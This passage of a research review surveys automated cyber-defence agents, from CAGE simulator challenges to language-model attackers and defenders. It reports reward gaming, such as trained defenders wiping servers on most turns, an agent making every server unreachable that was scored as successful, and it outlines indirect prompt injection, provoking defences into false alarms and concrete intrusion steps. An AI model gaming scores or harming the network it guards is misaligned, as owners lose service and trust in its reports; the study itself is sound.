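| 10 | Single agent | −17.2 | −22.9 |
| 14 | Specialists with a selector | −17.4 | −57.7 |
| 16 | Single agent with an added incentive to explore | −54.0 | −28.7 |
| 17 | Voting, without PPO | −24.0 | −67.9 |

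Agent 1, presumably CardiffUni's, has the best total over all the games. Against B-line, it lost about 0.14 points per turn, slightly more than the penalty for one user machine under the attacker's control. By this measure, the leading agents protected the network very well.

They did so partly by recognising the script. In a typical design with a selector, the entrant trains one defender against B-line and another against Meander. The selector identifies the attacker from the start of the game and hands control to the matching specialist. DST Group, the Australian agency behind CybORG, supplied attackers with the challenge for entrants to test against, so preparing a specialist for each was a sensible way to win. This approach would be much less useful against an attacker that matched neither script. Skill against one script can carry over poorly even to the other, as Agents 14 and 16 show.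 Each did reasonably well against one attacker and lost more than 50 points a game to the other.

How well a team trained its agent probably mattered more than which design it chose. Kiely and colleagues conclude that the selector designs were the most effective class. The best selectors were the most effective agents, but the class also includes Agent 14, and scores within the class vary by far more than the gap between Agent 1 and the best voting agent.

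The leading agents used their turns differently. Agents 2 and 3 relied on decoys. A decoy takes one turn to set up, and the attacker usually needs at least two to discover that it has attacked a fake, so each decoy it attacks gains the defender time. Agent 2 placed mostly one kind of decoy against B-line, which keeps trying the same plan. Against Meander, it spread several kinds around the network and restored more machines. Agent 1 placed fewer decoys, especially in longer games, and spent more turns analysing machines and removing intruders.

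Kiely and colleagues credit Agent 1's success to removing the attacker before it could gain full control. That is hard to reconcile with the Turing Institute's guide, according to which Remove fails if the attacker raises its access in the turn after breaking in. The organisers' charts count how often an agent chose each action but do not measure its effect. Remove carried no penalty, and the original simulator always reported it as successful, even when it had failed. An agent could therefore have kept choosing it to no purpose. Some of Agent 1's apparent strategy may have had no effect, with the real protection coming from its decoys and a few well-timed restorations.

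The simulator had other faults that could have shaped what the agents learned. *CybORG++* (Emerson, Bates and colleagues, 2024) found that it treated one kind of decoy as another and that no action could remove a third kind once deployed. Only certain exploits reliably triggered the penalty for a compromised machine, and on some machines the blue agent missed far more break-ins than it should have. An agent trained in such a simulator may learn to ignore intrusions that carry no penalty, which helps its score but would be dangerous outside the simulator.

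### Wiping machines on almost every turn

In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) used PPO with its default settings to train 25 agents on the second challenge's scoring, in a faster copy of the simulator. They then recorded what the agents did against B-line. In a game of 100 turns, an agent restored machines about 86 times on average, and two thirds of those restorations were on enterprise servers. Each restoration loses the agent 1 point, so restorations account for most of the about 99 points that an agent lost per game.

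A real network whose servers went down on most turns would be close to useless, even if the intruder got nowhere. But the leading entries can't have restored servers that often. Agent 1 lost about 14 points per game to the same attacker, so it averaged at most 14 restorations per game. The scoring rule is thus compatible with both rare and frequent restoration. The frequent restoration looks like the result of incomplete training, a realistic risk for anyone who applies a standard method without much tuning.

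Bates and colleagues blame the scoring, including how heavily it penalizes restorations relative to intrusions. It gives an agent little immediate reason to restore a user machine, even though the attacker must pass through one to reach anything important. The penalty for a compromised server is also no larger when the attacker is about to sabotage it than when the attacker cannot yet use it against the factory.

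They tried a simpler reward, which gives the agent 1 point for every turn in which the attacker holds no new machine and remains in the user subnet. It contains no charge for restoring, yet agents trained on it restored less often:

| Average per 100-turn game | Challenge 2 scoring | Simpler reward |
|---|---|---|
| Restorations | 86 | 66 |
| of which user machines | 16 | 63 |
| Times red gained full control of an enterprise server | 21.8 | 1.3 |
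| Times red gained full control of the operational server | 8.1 | 0.3 |
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.03 | 0.28 |

Bates and colleagues regard the second agent as closer to what a network's owner wants, because it keeps the intruder among the least important machines. That seems right on most rows. But the intruder disrupted the factory about nine times as often against the second agent, so an owner who cares mainly about the factory might prefer the first. Under the challenge's own scoring, the agents with the simpler reward lost more points on average, 1.37 a turn compared with 0.99.

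The simpler reward does not always prevent over-response. Even 66 restorations in 100 turns is a lot. In a second simulator, where the attacker moved first each turn, agents trained with a similar reward restored a machine on all 100 turns. They had the best scores there because the score counted only compromised machines, so constant restoring carried no penalty.

### Five defenders and the people they protect

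The fourth challenge changed the scoring of disruption. A simulated user on every machine tries to work there or reach a service elsewhere, and the defenders lose points each time a user fails, whether the attacker or a defender is responsible. Analysing a machine takes two turns, removing an intruder takes three, and restoring a machine takes five.

The penalty for interrupting a user's work depends on the stage of the mission. The defender loses 1 point for each failed piece of local work in one of the base's operational zones during a quiet phase, and 10 points while that zone's mission is active. Restoring a machine keeps its user from working for five turns, so wiping a healthy machine could lose the defender up to 5 points in the quiet phase and up to 50 during the mission. Each successful act of sabotage by the attacker in the same zone loses the defender 10 points, so one false alarm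 during the mission can do as much damage to the score as five of them. In the second challenge, the penalty for every restoration was 1 point.

False alarms are also frequent, because every user action has a 1 per cent chance of looking malicious. The number of machines varies from game to game, but the defended zones hold about 70 on average if the simulator draws each number in its range equally often. With one user per machine acting every turn, that would produce about 350 false alerts in a 500-turn game. Some alerts will be genuine, because users occasionally open a phishing email and let in a new attacker, and the attacker keeps a permanent foothold in a contractor's network that nobody defends.

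Waiting for certainty also gives the attacker time. After breaking into a machine, the attacker needs two turns to gain full control and two more to disrupt it. A defender that spends two turns on analysis and then restores the machine is busy for seven turns in total. It can instead block traffic from a whole zone in one turn, but this also cuts off legitimate users.

Four of the five defenders each protect one zone, and the fifth protects the headquarters' three zones. Each sees only what happens in its own part of the network, and some can send the others an eight-bit message each turn. The organisers tested entries in 100 randomly generated games against a scripted attacker. Varying the network made its layout harder to memorise, but the defenders still had only one attacking program to learn.

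### Where rules beat learning

*Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (2025) describes one of the entries. Singh, Rathbun and colleagues divided the job into investigating machines, repairing them and controlling traffic between zones. For each task they trained a separate policy, which is a learned way of choosing an action in a given situation. They then compared two ways of choosing among the three policies. Hand-written rules based on evidence of an intrusion scored −129.5 in training. A learned method scored about −181.6, roughly the same as agents that had learned the whole job undivided.

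The rules did better because they switched to the repair policy promptly, before an attack could escalate. The defenders still needed training to repair a network well, but a human expert's rules for when to start repairing apparently worked better than what training produced. This fits the second challenge, where the best overall agent also combined learning with some rules. Singh and colleagues add that a learned chooser remains useful where nobody can write good rules, and it trained three to five times faster than agents that learned everything from scratch.

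Rigoni, Cunha and colleagues, in *Collaborative Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defense* (2026), trained defenders for the fourth challenge using several standard methods and examined how they behaved. PPO again performed best. The five defenders shared a score but apparently had little use for coordination. Training them with shared information gave no lasting advantage over training each one separately, and letting them exchange messages brought no clear improvement.

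Rigoni and colleagues also found no consistent relationship between what the attacker did and what the defenders did next. The most common action at each stage of an attack followed a rough pattern, with mild measures while the attacker was still scanning and stronger ones after it had broken in. But the defenders often kept analysing a machine that the attacker already fully controlled, when they should have been clearing it. Rigoni and colleagues left the Sleep action out of the analysis to make the pattern easier to read, so their results give little information about how often the defenders sensibly did nothing. Their agents also scored below the best entries, and the researchers judged the learned policies unsuitable for real networks.

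KEEP, Cybermonic's entry, was among the best and behaved with more restraint. It represents the network as a graph of connected machines, files and ports, which probably helps when the layout changes from game to game. In a game that Castro and colleagues examined, a KEEP defender spent most of its turns monitoring, sleeping or removing intruders, and restored machines or blocked traffic only as a last resort. It seems to have learned to leave healthy machines alone because the scoring rule penalizes every interruption to a user.

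### Language models in the same seats

Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, replaced some or all of the five trained defenders with language-model agents. On each turn, each agent received a written summary of the alerts in its zone and replied with an action and a reason for it. The instructions described the agent as a cybersecurity expert defending a network, without mentioning that this was a game or how it was scored.

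Castro and colleagues also gave the eight-bit message a fixed meaning. Five bits marked which defenders' zones seemed to be the source of suspicious activity, two gave the level of compromise in the sender's own zone, and the last showed whether the sender was busy.

Castro and colleagues tested a full team of each type against several versions of the scripted attacker, which differed in whether they favoured speed, stealth or particular kinds of damage. The team of KEEP defenders averaged −493 points, and its results hardly varied between attackers. A team running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini averaged −2,547. Against the attacker that concentrated on disrupting important services, the language-model team scored worse than having no defenders at all. Presumably its own measures kept users from working, although chance may partly explain the result, since there were only two games per setting.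 Castro and colleagues consider the score misleading here because it penalises lost availability but gives little weight to an intruder who quietly holds high privileges.

A single language-model defender, this time running on OpenAI's o3-mini alongside four KEEP defenders, showed the opposite bias to the agents Bates and colleagues had trained. It avoided Restore and preferred to analyse machines and place decoys, perhaps because its instructions described how restoring disrupts users. It also sometimes misread the messages, for example by attributing one defender's warning to another. Such an error is worse than a wasted turn if it leads the agent to block traffic from the wrong zone.

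The comparison favours the trained agents because they had trained on this simulator and its scoring system, and the language models had not. The language models were also small models from 2024 and early 2025, so the gap in points is a poor guide to current systems. The trained team played two 500-turn games in 45 seconds, about a hundred times faster than the language-model team, which took 4,705 seconds. The language-model team still took under five seconds per turn for all five defenders, which is fast enough for many real incidents.

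### From the simulator to real machines

DST Group designed its *Cyber Operations Research Gym (CybORG)* to allow more realistic tests. It has one interface for both simulated networks and emulated ones, in which cloud virtual machines run real operating systems and services. An agent could in principle train in the fast simulation and then be tested in the slower emulation. However, all the challenge scores come from simulation, as do the later results of Singh, Rigoni, Castro and their colleagues.

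Even a small change to the simulator's conventions can hurt a trained defender. In Bates and colleagues' second simulator, the attacker normally moved first and the defender second, in both training and play. When the order varied, and the attacker sometimes moved twice in a row, the average number of compromised machines rose from 0.9 to 4.5 for agents with the best reward function and from 5.7 to 13.2 for those with the most elaborate one. These agents had trained under the varying order, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain the increase. Real attackers don't take turns, and unlike the scripts in these experiments, they can change their methods.

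Some trained defenders from outside the CAGE challenges have run on real equipment. One project trained a defender in its own simulator and then ran it on a physical testbed of sensors, a robot, servers and laptops. When attackers opened a channel for controlling a machine remotely, the defender blocked that connection and left the machine running. The British defence programme that funded Bates and colleagues' study also supported this project. By 2024, the programme's trained defenders had successfully protected networks of up to about 20 machines, while a real organisation may have hundreds or thousands.

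## Trained defenders against attackers that adapt

A defender trained only against fixed scripts, as in the CAGE challenges, can keep a weakness indefinitely without losing points for it if no script exploits it. An attacker that learns is more likely to find the weakness.

*The MAL Simulator* (2026) gives an example from a different network simulator, in which scripted attackers took the various routes through the network about equally often. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning preferred the route through software vulnerabilities, which was quicker and had fewer steps that a defender could observe. Every defender scored significantly worse against this attacker, possibly because of that preference.

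*Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) recommended research into whether defending agents need to train against attacking agents. Experiments in a simulator called Yawning Titan suggest that such training helps. Defenders trained there against attackers that learn also did well against scripted attackers that were not used in their training.

### Best response and exploitability

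In rock-paper-scissors, paper is the best response to an opponent who always plays rock. A player can also have a best response to an opponent who mixes strategies.

Exploitability measures how far a pair of strategies is from being stable. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, define it as the most that either side could gain by changing its own strategy while the other side's stays the same:

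exploitability = the larger of (attacker's best possible gain, defender's best possible gain)

When it is zero, the pair is a Nash equilibrium, which Bao and colleagues looked for in their model of the 2016 final.

Suppose a defender loses 10 points a game to the attacker it trained against, and a newly trained attacker makes it lose 40. Its exploitability is then at least 30 points, and may be higher because training doesn't always find the best attack. For the same reason, a defender may still be weak even if the new attacker does no better than the old one.

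### The double-oracle procedure

A defender could simply retrain against the new attacker, but it might then forget how to handle the old one. The double-oracle procedure avoids this by keeping every strategy that either side has learned. An oracle here is any method of finding a best response. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) uses reinforcement learning for this, which gives approximate best responses. The procedure works as follows:

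1. Start with at least one strategy for each side, and simulate every pairing to see how many points the defender loses.
2. Solve the resulting table as a game. The solution gives each side a mix, such as using one strategy in half of its games and another in the rest.
3. Hold each side's mix fixed and train a best response to it for the other side.
4. If a new strategy improves on its own side's current mix, add it to that side's pool, simulate the new pairings and return to step 2. If neither side can improve, stop.

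In this invented game, the numbers are the points a defender loses, and the attacker gains the same amount:

| | Attacker takes the short route | Attacker takes the long route | Attacker switches midway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender guards the short route | 10 | 40 | 35 |
| Defender guards the long route | 50 | 20 | 55 |
| Defender watches both | 25 | 25 | 30 |

At first each side knows one strategy. The attacker takes the short route, and the defender guards it and loses 10. The attacker's best response is to take the long route, which raises the defender's loss to 40. The defender's best response is then to guard the long route, which lowers the loss to 20.

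Each side now has two strategies, and a defender that always guarded the same route would lose heavily on the other. In equilibrium, the defender guards each route in half its games, while the attacker takes the short route a third of the time and the long route two thirds of the time. The defender loses 30 on average, whichever route the attacker takes.

Both sides then train against these mixes. The attacker finds that switching midway makes the defender lose (35 + 55) / 2 = 45, a gain of 15. The defender finds that it would lose only 25 against the attacker's old mix if it watched both routes, a gain of 5. The exploitability of the earlier solution was therefore 15.

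With all nine numbers in the table, the defender watches both routes, the attacker switches midway, and the defender loses 30. Neither side can do better by changing its strategy, so the procedure stops. The defender also lost 30 in the smaller game, but that loss would have risen to 45 as soon as the attacker learned to switch. In the full table, a defender who watches both routes loses at most 30.

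With a real simulator, estimating each of these numbers takes many simulated games, and two pools of 20 strategies have 400 pairings. Lanier and colleagues save time by simulating the pairings most likely to affect the equilibrium and predicting the results of the others. In two cyber-defence simulators, their method found strategies that were less exploitable than those found by the alternative methods when the amount of simulation was tightly limited.

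Training the best responses also takes a lot of computation. Palmer, Swaby and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents*, applied the double-oracle procedure to trained cyber defenders and sped it up with potential-based reward shaping. This technique assigns a value to every situation, adds to the agent's reward when it moves to a better one, and removes the extra reward if it goes back. The agent gets feedback earlier but can't increase its total reward by repeatedly leaving and returning to the same situation, so the best strategy stays the same.

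Palmer and colleagues also let several training methods supply best responses within the same game, which allows a fuller comparison of the growing number of published designs. In an earlier trial at the defence company BAE Systems, this approach made the defenders less exploitable in a simulator called PrimAITE.

### A language model plans and a controller acts

Much of the recent work on CAGE 4 trains a new attacker against a defender that no longer learns, which is only the attacker's half of one round. The attacker in *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness* (Shaikh, Bastian and Shah, 2026) has two parts. Every 20 turns, or sooner if an action fails, a language model reads a summary of what the attacker has found and chooses a kind of action, a target and a level of risk. On every turn, a controller picks one of ten actions, such as scanning a machine or exploiting a service.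 The researchers trained only the controller, using PPO.

The controller's reward combined the defender's losses with bonuses for progress. It earned 5 points for breaking into a machine, 3 for gaining full control, 5 for disrupting it, and 8 for its first break-in in a defended subnet. Following the language model's plan earned 1 more. The opponent was H-MARL Expert, the version of Singh and colleagues' defender in which hand-written rules choose among trained policies. Each attacker played 200 games of up to 500 turns:

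| Attacker | Games with at least one break-in |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, a small general-purpose model, with the controller | 200 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B, a model trained on security texts, with the controller | 188 |
| QwQ-32B alone, the best of 14 language models | 60 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B alone | 13 |
| Qwen3-1.7B alone | 2 |
| Controller alone | 0 |

The combination succeeded where its parts mostly failed, but the gap is less impressive than it looks because the controller alone was a weak baseline. On its own, the controller spent almost every turn looking for more machines and never broke into one. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the reward for the combined system and didn't adjust it for the controller alone.

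One break-in in 500 turns is also a low bar. In another version, the language model wrote notes on each game for use in the next. That attacker broke in during 199 of 200 games but took only 541 attacking actions in total, fewer than three per game. That is enough to enter a machine but hardly enough for a sustained campaign, and H-MARL may have removed the intruder soon afterwards. The study measured break-ins, attacking actions and discovered machines, but not the points the defender lost.

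### How much the defenders lost

Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026) measured those losses in *Trident* by training a separate attacker against each of four CAGE 4 defenders, which did not learn in response. In each attacker, a planner, which is a language model with 7 billion parameters, reads a summary of an earlier game and writes a plan. A second model turns the plan into a program that plays a whole game. During training, the planner wrote eight plans at a time and the simulator scored them. An update between games then made the planner more likely to produce plans like the better ones.

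Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, used a much simpler attacker that doesn't learn. They edited the standard attack script by hand so that it gains full control sooner, returns more often to machines it already controls, and spends more of its time on disruption.

| Defender | Standard script | Attacker trained with plain PPO | Trident's planner, untrained | Trident's planner, trained | Script edited by hand |
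|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP's graph-based design | 202 | 311 | 499 | 2,084 | 1,116 |
| H-MARL with hand-written rules | 133 | 272 | 598 | 850 | 843 |
| H-MARL, apparently with a learned chooser | 941 | 315 | 1,701 | 2,242 | – |
| Five separately trained PPO defenders | 171 | 262 | 436 | 1,717 | – |

The numbers are average points lost per game. The last column comes from Rice and colleagues. They also ran both defenders against the standard script and got similar losses, 187 for KEEP and 136 for H-MARL.

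On average, the defenders lost 628 per cent more points to the trained planner than to the standard script. Chance can't explain this, since Rice and colleagues found that two identical KEEP defenders differed by at most about 15 points on the same 100 games. Something may have been wrong with the copy of the third defender, though, because it lost 941 points even to the script, about five times what Singh and colleagues had reported for their learned chooser.

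The attacker trained with plain PPO raised the losses by only 36 per cent on average. Researchers who used only that attacker might have concluded that KEEP was fairly robust. But in a second simulator, CyberWheel, plain PPO did slightly more damage than Trident. Neither method reliably finds the worst attack, so there is good reason to use several oracles, as Palmer and colleagues do.

A few hand edits to the script that defenders trained against did almost as much damage to H-MARL as the trained planner did. This complicates the usual explanation, given by Masukawa and colleagues, that defenders lose because training only against a script leaves them with blind spots. A harsher attacker would hurt almost any defender, including one with no blind spots.

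Telling the two explanations apart would require training a new defender against the harsher attacker. If the new defender lost only 200 points, H-MARL's old training would be largely to blame, but if it still lost 800, the game itself would be hard to defend. Masukawa and colleagues leave training stronger defenders to later work.

If a defender does better after being retrained once, the improvement could be luck. Rice and colleagues repaired parts of KEEP's training code and trained it from scratch three times, changing only the random numbers between runs. Against the standard script, the three resulting defenders lost between 190 and 317 points, while the published one lost 191.

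### Provoking a defender into harming its own network

CAGE 4 defenders can do a lot of damage by restoring machines that people are using. Rice and colleagues found that the simulator also deducts 1 point for every restoration, a penalty missing from the challenge's published reward tables. That penalty accounts for 41 per cent of the points KEEP lost against the standard script, which implies nearly 80 restorations a game. By KEEP's own criterion, only 46 per cent of its restorations were correct.

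An attacker that aimed only to lower the defender's score would do better to cause false alarms than to commit sabotage, if it had an easy way to do so, because one false alarm during a mission can lose the defender as many points as five acts of sabotage. H-MARL Expert looks especially vulnerable to this, since its rules switch a defender to restoring a machine when it detects malicious files there. In the simulator, those files appear when the attacker breaks in or raises its access. On a real network, an intruder might be able to plant something suspicious with much less effort.

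Trident's attackers were unlikely to discover this trick, because they earned rewards for break-ins and disruption rather than for the defender's mistakes. *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* (2026) reports that several learned attackers lowered defenders' scores much further than the B-line and Meander scripts did. One of them made less progress towards its own objective than attackers rewarded for progress, so a defender's score can fall even when the intruder isn't close to its goal.

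In *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026) describe how an intruder could provoke a real network's automated defence into disrupting the network. The intruder uses the network's own legitimate tools and tampers with the data that monitoring systems collect. The defence then misreads harmless activity as hostile and may shut down healthy services.

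Their remedy restricts the order in which the defence can act. It learns from past records which events cause which, then builds a map of permitted steps so that the defence can't take a disruptive step before collecting the relevant evidence. Within that map, one trained policy favours responding to threats and another favours caution. They call the cautious policy the red team, although it is an internal critic and doesn't carry out attacks. When there is little evidence or the policies disagree, the system can refer the case to a person.

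On recorded traffic from internet-connected devices, this system raised false alarms on 1.8 per cent of harmless cases, compared with 8.4 to 11.2 per cent for three earlier systems. It still caught 96 per cent of the attacks. This is good evidence that the system makes fewer ordinary mistakes, but only weak evidence that it would resist deliberate provocation. Recorded traffic cannot react to a defence, and an intruder who knew what evidence the map required might be able to fake it.

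### Settling, cycling or escalating

If each side retrains only against the other's latest version, the two can end up repeating the same strategies. In the invented game without its third row and column, for example, the attacker moves to the long route, the defender follows, the attacker returns to the short route, and the defender follows again. Each retraining looks like progress because it beats the current opponent, but after four of them both sides are back where they started. *Competitive RL for ACO*, a thesis from the Royal Military College of Canada, charts what it calls a strategic cycle in CybORG.

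The double-oracle procedure prevents such cycles by keeping old opponents in the pool. If there are finitely many strategies and the best responses are exact, it must end at an equilibrium, because every round except the last adds a new strategy. With trained best responses, it can also stop because training failed to find a better strategy. If Shaikh and colleagues' controller had been the attacker's only oracle against H-MARL, it would have added nothing to the attacker's pool, and H-MARL would have looked unbeatable.

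Shahid, Ishum and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Offensive and Defensive Agents*, trained an attacker and a defender in a small zero-sum game. The attacker used brute force on a service, while the defender could set traps and limit traffic. The reward design and training schedule were crucial to stable learning in this game.

The clearest measurements of co-training come from a different kind of attack. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a language-model agent will read, hoping that the agent will follow them. *CoDeL* (2026) trained attackers and defenders for this over ten rounds, and repeated the experiment with one side frozen:

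| Who learns | Attack success in the first round | Attack success in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 29.4% | 3.2% |
| Only the defender | 40.4% | 0% |
| Only the attacker | 27.3% | 66.2% |

The attacker more than doubled its success against a defender that had stopped learning, much as the CAGE results would suggest. When both sides kept learning, the defender gained the advantage. The perfect record in the second row is the least informative result, because that defender faced a fixed set of attacks and had nearly exhausted them after three rounds.

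Ten rounds aren't enough to tell whether the exchange had settled. The attacker may have run out of weaknesses to exploit, or its search may have been too poor to find the remaining ones. Training a fresh attacker at length against the final defender would be a better test, because it would estimate how exploitable that defender is.

Attacks in these experiments escalate only in a narrow sense. An attacker moves from scanning to sabotage because sabotage earns it more points, and Rice and colleagues made their attack script far more destructive just by changing how often it used each of its existing actions. The designers fix the points and the available actions, and the network resets after 500 turns. A CAGE defender cannot act on the attacker's own computers, so the two sides cannot trade ever stronger attacks.

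Whether a state escalates to a more serious kind of conflict depends partly on whom its government blames for an outage, whether it thinks the damage was deliberate, and what reply it considers justified. The rewards in these experiments don't represent those judgments. The two kinds of escalation could be connected if states gave the same agents both defensive and offensive work. According to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*, the US cyber strategy of March 2026 promises to use AI agents to "securely scale network defense and disruption". An intruder might provoke an agent with both jobs into damaging someone else's network instead of its own. The points that defenders lost in CAGE 4 don't measure how likely that is.

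## Language-model agents attacking and defending the same machines

The CAGE defenders choose from a short list of actions in a simulator. A language-model agent can type any command on a real computer, so it can rewrite a program, change a password or lock itself out of its own network. Since 2025, researchers have used such agents as both attackers and defenders, in attack-defence contests and on larger test networks. These experiments are the closest successors to the 2016 final, although each match has only two sides, so an agent can't capture one opponent's attack and reuse it against another.

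### Twenty-three matches of fifteen minutes

Balassone and colleagues ran 23 matches on Battlegrounds, an attack-defence platform run by the training company Hack The Box. In each match, two teams received identical Linux machines. Each team had one attacking and one defending agent, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent started with full control of its team's machine, while the attacking agent was given only the address of the opponent's. A team could earn up to 300 points for flags and up to 200 for keeping its services available.

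In 15 minutes, attackers broke into 13 of the 46 machines, captured an ordinary user's flag on six, and took full control of one. On that one, the agent logged in anonymously to a file server and found a database password in an old command history. The same password worked for remote login. The agent then noticed that the machine's copy of Python ran with administrator rights for every user, and used it to read the second flag.

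Twelve matches ended in a draw, most often with no flags captured and full availability on both sides. Availability decided ten of the 11 wins. Balassone and colleagues attribute three wins to flags, but in two of those matches each team had captured one flag, so availability made the difference. Defending agents often lost availability points through their own mistakes, such as changing remote-login settings that had nothing wrong with them.

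Both sides could change their plans after every command, but nothing carried over from one match to the next. In the log extracts that Balassone and colleagues published, the defenders showed little sign of responding to intruders and mostly searched their own machines for flaws. One found a service that started a reporting program in debugging mode, which would have let a visitor run commands. The defender saved a copy of the startup script, removed the debugging option and restarted the service.

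The matches were also partly supervised. The attacking agents had trouble opening a connection back from a machine they had broken into, so people had to steer them towards another method. The agents did not always follow this advice.

### Five ways to count the same defence

In the study's best-known result, defenders patched at least one flaw on 25 of the 46 machines (54.3 per cent), while attackers got into 13 (28.3 per cent). If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would occur by chance about 2 per cent of the time.

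However, a patch counts here even if it breaks the service or is made after an intruder has got in. Only 11 of the 25 patching teams also kept full availability, so the defenders' lead disappears if they must also keep their services fully available. Opponents broke into four of those 11 teams' machines, which leaves seven machines, or 15.2 per cent, with a patch, full availability and no break-in.

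The published match results allow two further counts, which appear in the last two rows:

| What counts as success | Machines out of 46 |
|---|---|
| Attacker captured a flag | 6 |
| Attacker got in | 13 |
| Defender patched a flaw | 25 |
| Defender patched a flaw and kept full availability | 11 |
| Defender did both, and nobody got in | 7 |
| Nobody got in | 33 |
| Nobody got in, and the service kept full availability | 18 |

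The defenders lead 25 to 13 in the first comparison but trail 7 to 13 in the second. In the second, a defender had to meet three conditions to succeed, while an attacker had to meet only one. That comparison also leaves out 26 machines on which neither side succeeded by these definitions.

A machine's owner would probably care most about the last row, where the service ran normally and nobody got in. On 11 of those 18 machines, the defender had patched nothing. As in the 2016 final, doing nothing often did no harm because the attackers were weak. Opponents broke into eight of the 25 patched machines and five of the 21 unpatched ones, so the patched machines did no better. This doesn't mean that patching was harmful, because a flaw that one copy of a model finds easily is probably easy for the opposing copy to find too, and some break-ins may have come before the patch.

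The sample is too small to support Balassone and colleagues' interpretation of the stricter comparisons as near-parity between attack and defence. Under the strictest definition, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a defenders' lead of about 4 percentage points to an attackers' lead of about 30. The matches are still evidence against the claim that attackers always have the advantage, at least for a model from May 2025 with 15 minutes to play.

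### Defenders that made their own servers unreachable

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, moved from single machines to whole networks. Most of them work for Alias Robotics, the Spanish company that also took part in the Battlegrounds study. The attacker always ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The defender ran on either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that the researchers present as suitable for organisations that can't send data to an outside provider. Both sides could adapt during a session, but there were no repeated rounds.

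The first tests used two networks and lasted an hour each. These are the flags the attacker captured:

| Defence | Network of 6 machines | Network of 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent guarding one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One agent on every machine | 0 | 0 |
| One agent controlling every machine | 0 | 0 |

In the last arrangement, a defender running on Opus 4.6 protected the larger network for only $1.31. The successful defenders on that network had set every machine's firewall to drop incoming traffic by default, which made every server unreachable. This would have shut out ordinary users along with the attacker, but the scoring did not account for it. On Battlegrounds, the same move would have lost a team its availability points.

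The study's measure of defensive success is also generous because it counts every flag the attacker failed to capture as a success for the defender. One agent guarded a database that the attacker never reached. That agent scored 33 per cent, even though the attacker took 20 flags, as many as with no defence.

*BlueSTAR* (2026), which describes a language-model defender tested on live networks, uses a measure that avoids the first problem. The measure combines how far the attacker spreads, whether it achieves its objectives and how much damage the defence itself causes, weighted by the organisation's priorities.

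### A password in the defender's own logs

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues then used two more realistic networks from a company that supplies military and government exercises. Both were smaller than the 30-machine network. The defender received the network's documentation, every administrator password and a 30-minute head start.

The first network imitated a technology company. The Opus 4.6 defender changed all the passwords in the company's central directory of accounts and blocked an address that had made thousands of login guesses. But it left the default password on the system that monitored the network. The attacker logged in there and found a new administrator password in the records of the commands the defender had used to change passwords. About four and a half hours into the session, it used that password to copy the stored credentials of every account in the directory.

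Changing the password wrote the new one into a record that the attacker could read. This is one of the clearest cases of a defensive move helping the opponent. It resembles patch-based exploit generation, in which an attacker uses a published fix to find the flaw, although here the defender did not publish anything deliberately.

The attacker gained full control of six machines in this session, compared with 11 in its best session without a defender. This comparison may overstate the defender's effect, because each version of the experiment ran only once or twice. Another session without a defender also ended with six, partly because some workstations crashed.

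The alias2-mini defender noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with two hours for the Opus 4.6 defender, but it made little use of the early warning. It changed none of the directory's passwords, and in the fourth hour it locked itself out of its own computer by turning off password login without first installing a key. The attacker again took 11 machines.

The second network connected a healthcare provider to a government agency. The attacker failed to take over any machines there in either defended session. The Opus 4.6 defender detected the attacker after 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later. The attacker spent the remaining six hours disguising its address and looking for other routes, without success.

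Without a defender, the attacker took 16 machines in about 48 hours over several sessions. The two defended sessions, in which it took none, lasted less than seven hours and less than five. It is fairer to compare them with the first undefended session, in which the attacker took three machines in a little over four hours. The alias2-mini defender also deserves little credit for its result, because it put its firewall rules on its own computer and watched the wrong part of the network. Strong passwords that were already in place kept the attacker out.

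In their summary, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say the defenders reduced the attacker's success to between 0 and 55 per cent. That range leaves out the weaker defences, including the single-machine defence against which the attacker captured 21 of 30 flags and the alias2-mini session in which it took 11 of 13 machines. They also acknowledge that the attacker was noisy. Although instructed to be stealthy, it scanned machines and guessed passwords so often that the defenders probably had an easier job than they would against a careful intruder.

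### What changed over repeated rounds

*RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran up to five rounds of attack and patching on one web application, a pharmacy management system with ten known flaws. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash was both attacker and defender. In each round, the attacker probed the application and wrote a report identifying the faulty file and the cause of the flaw. The defender used the report to write a patch, then restarted the application. A test then checked whether the attack still worked and whether the application still functioned.

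The defence success rate reached 80 per cent in the third round and 90 per cent in the fifth. Successful attacks, counted as a running total that could not fall, rose from five to seven over the same period. Huang and colleagues interpret these results as improvement on both sides, but the attacker found only two new exploits in four more rounds, which suggests that new ones were getting harder to find. Since only seven exploits ever succeeded against ten flaws, part of the 90 per cent may also reflect attacks that never worked.

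The researchers reset both agents between rounds, so neither learned from earlier rounds and only the patched application carried over. The attacking agent also sent the defender an explanation of the flaw, which a real attacker would not do, so the experiment is closer to an automated security test than to a contest.

Huang and colleagues compared their method, in which the agents oppose each other, with a system in which the agents cooperated. The cooperating agents' patches broke the application in up to 60 per cent of cases, and the attack then failed because the service no longer worked. The defender in Huang and colleagues' method, guided by the attacker's reports, caused no such failures. If the score had counted only failed attacks, the broken applications would have passed as successful defences.

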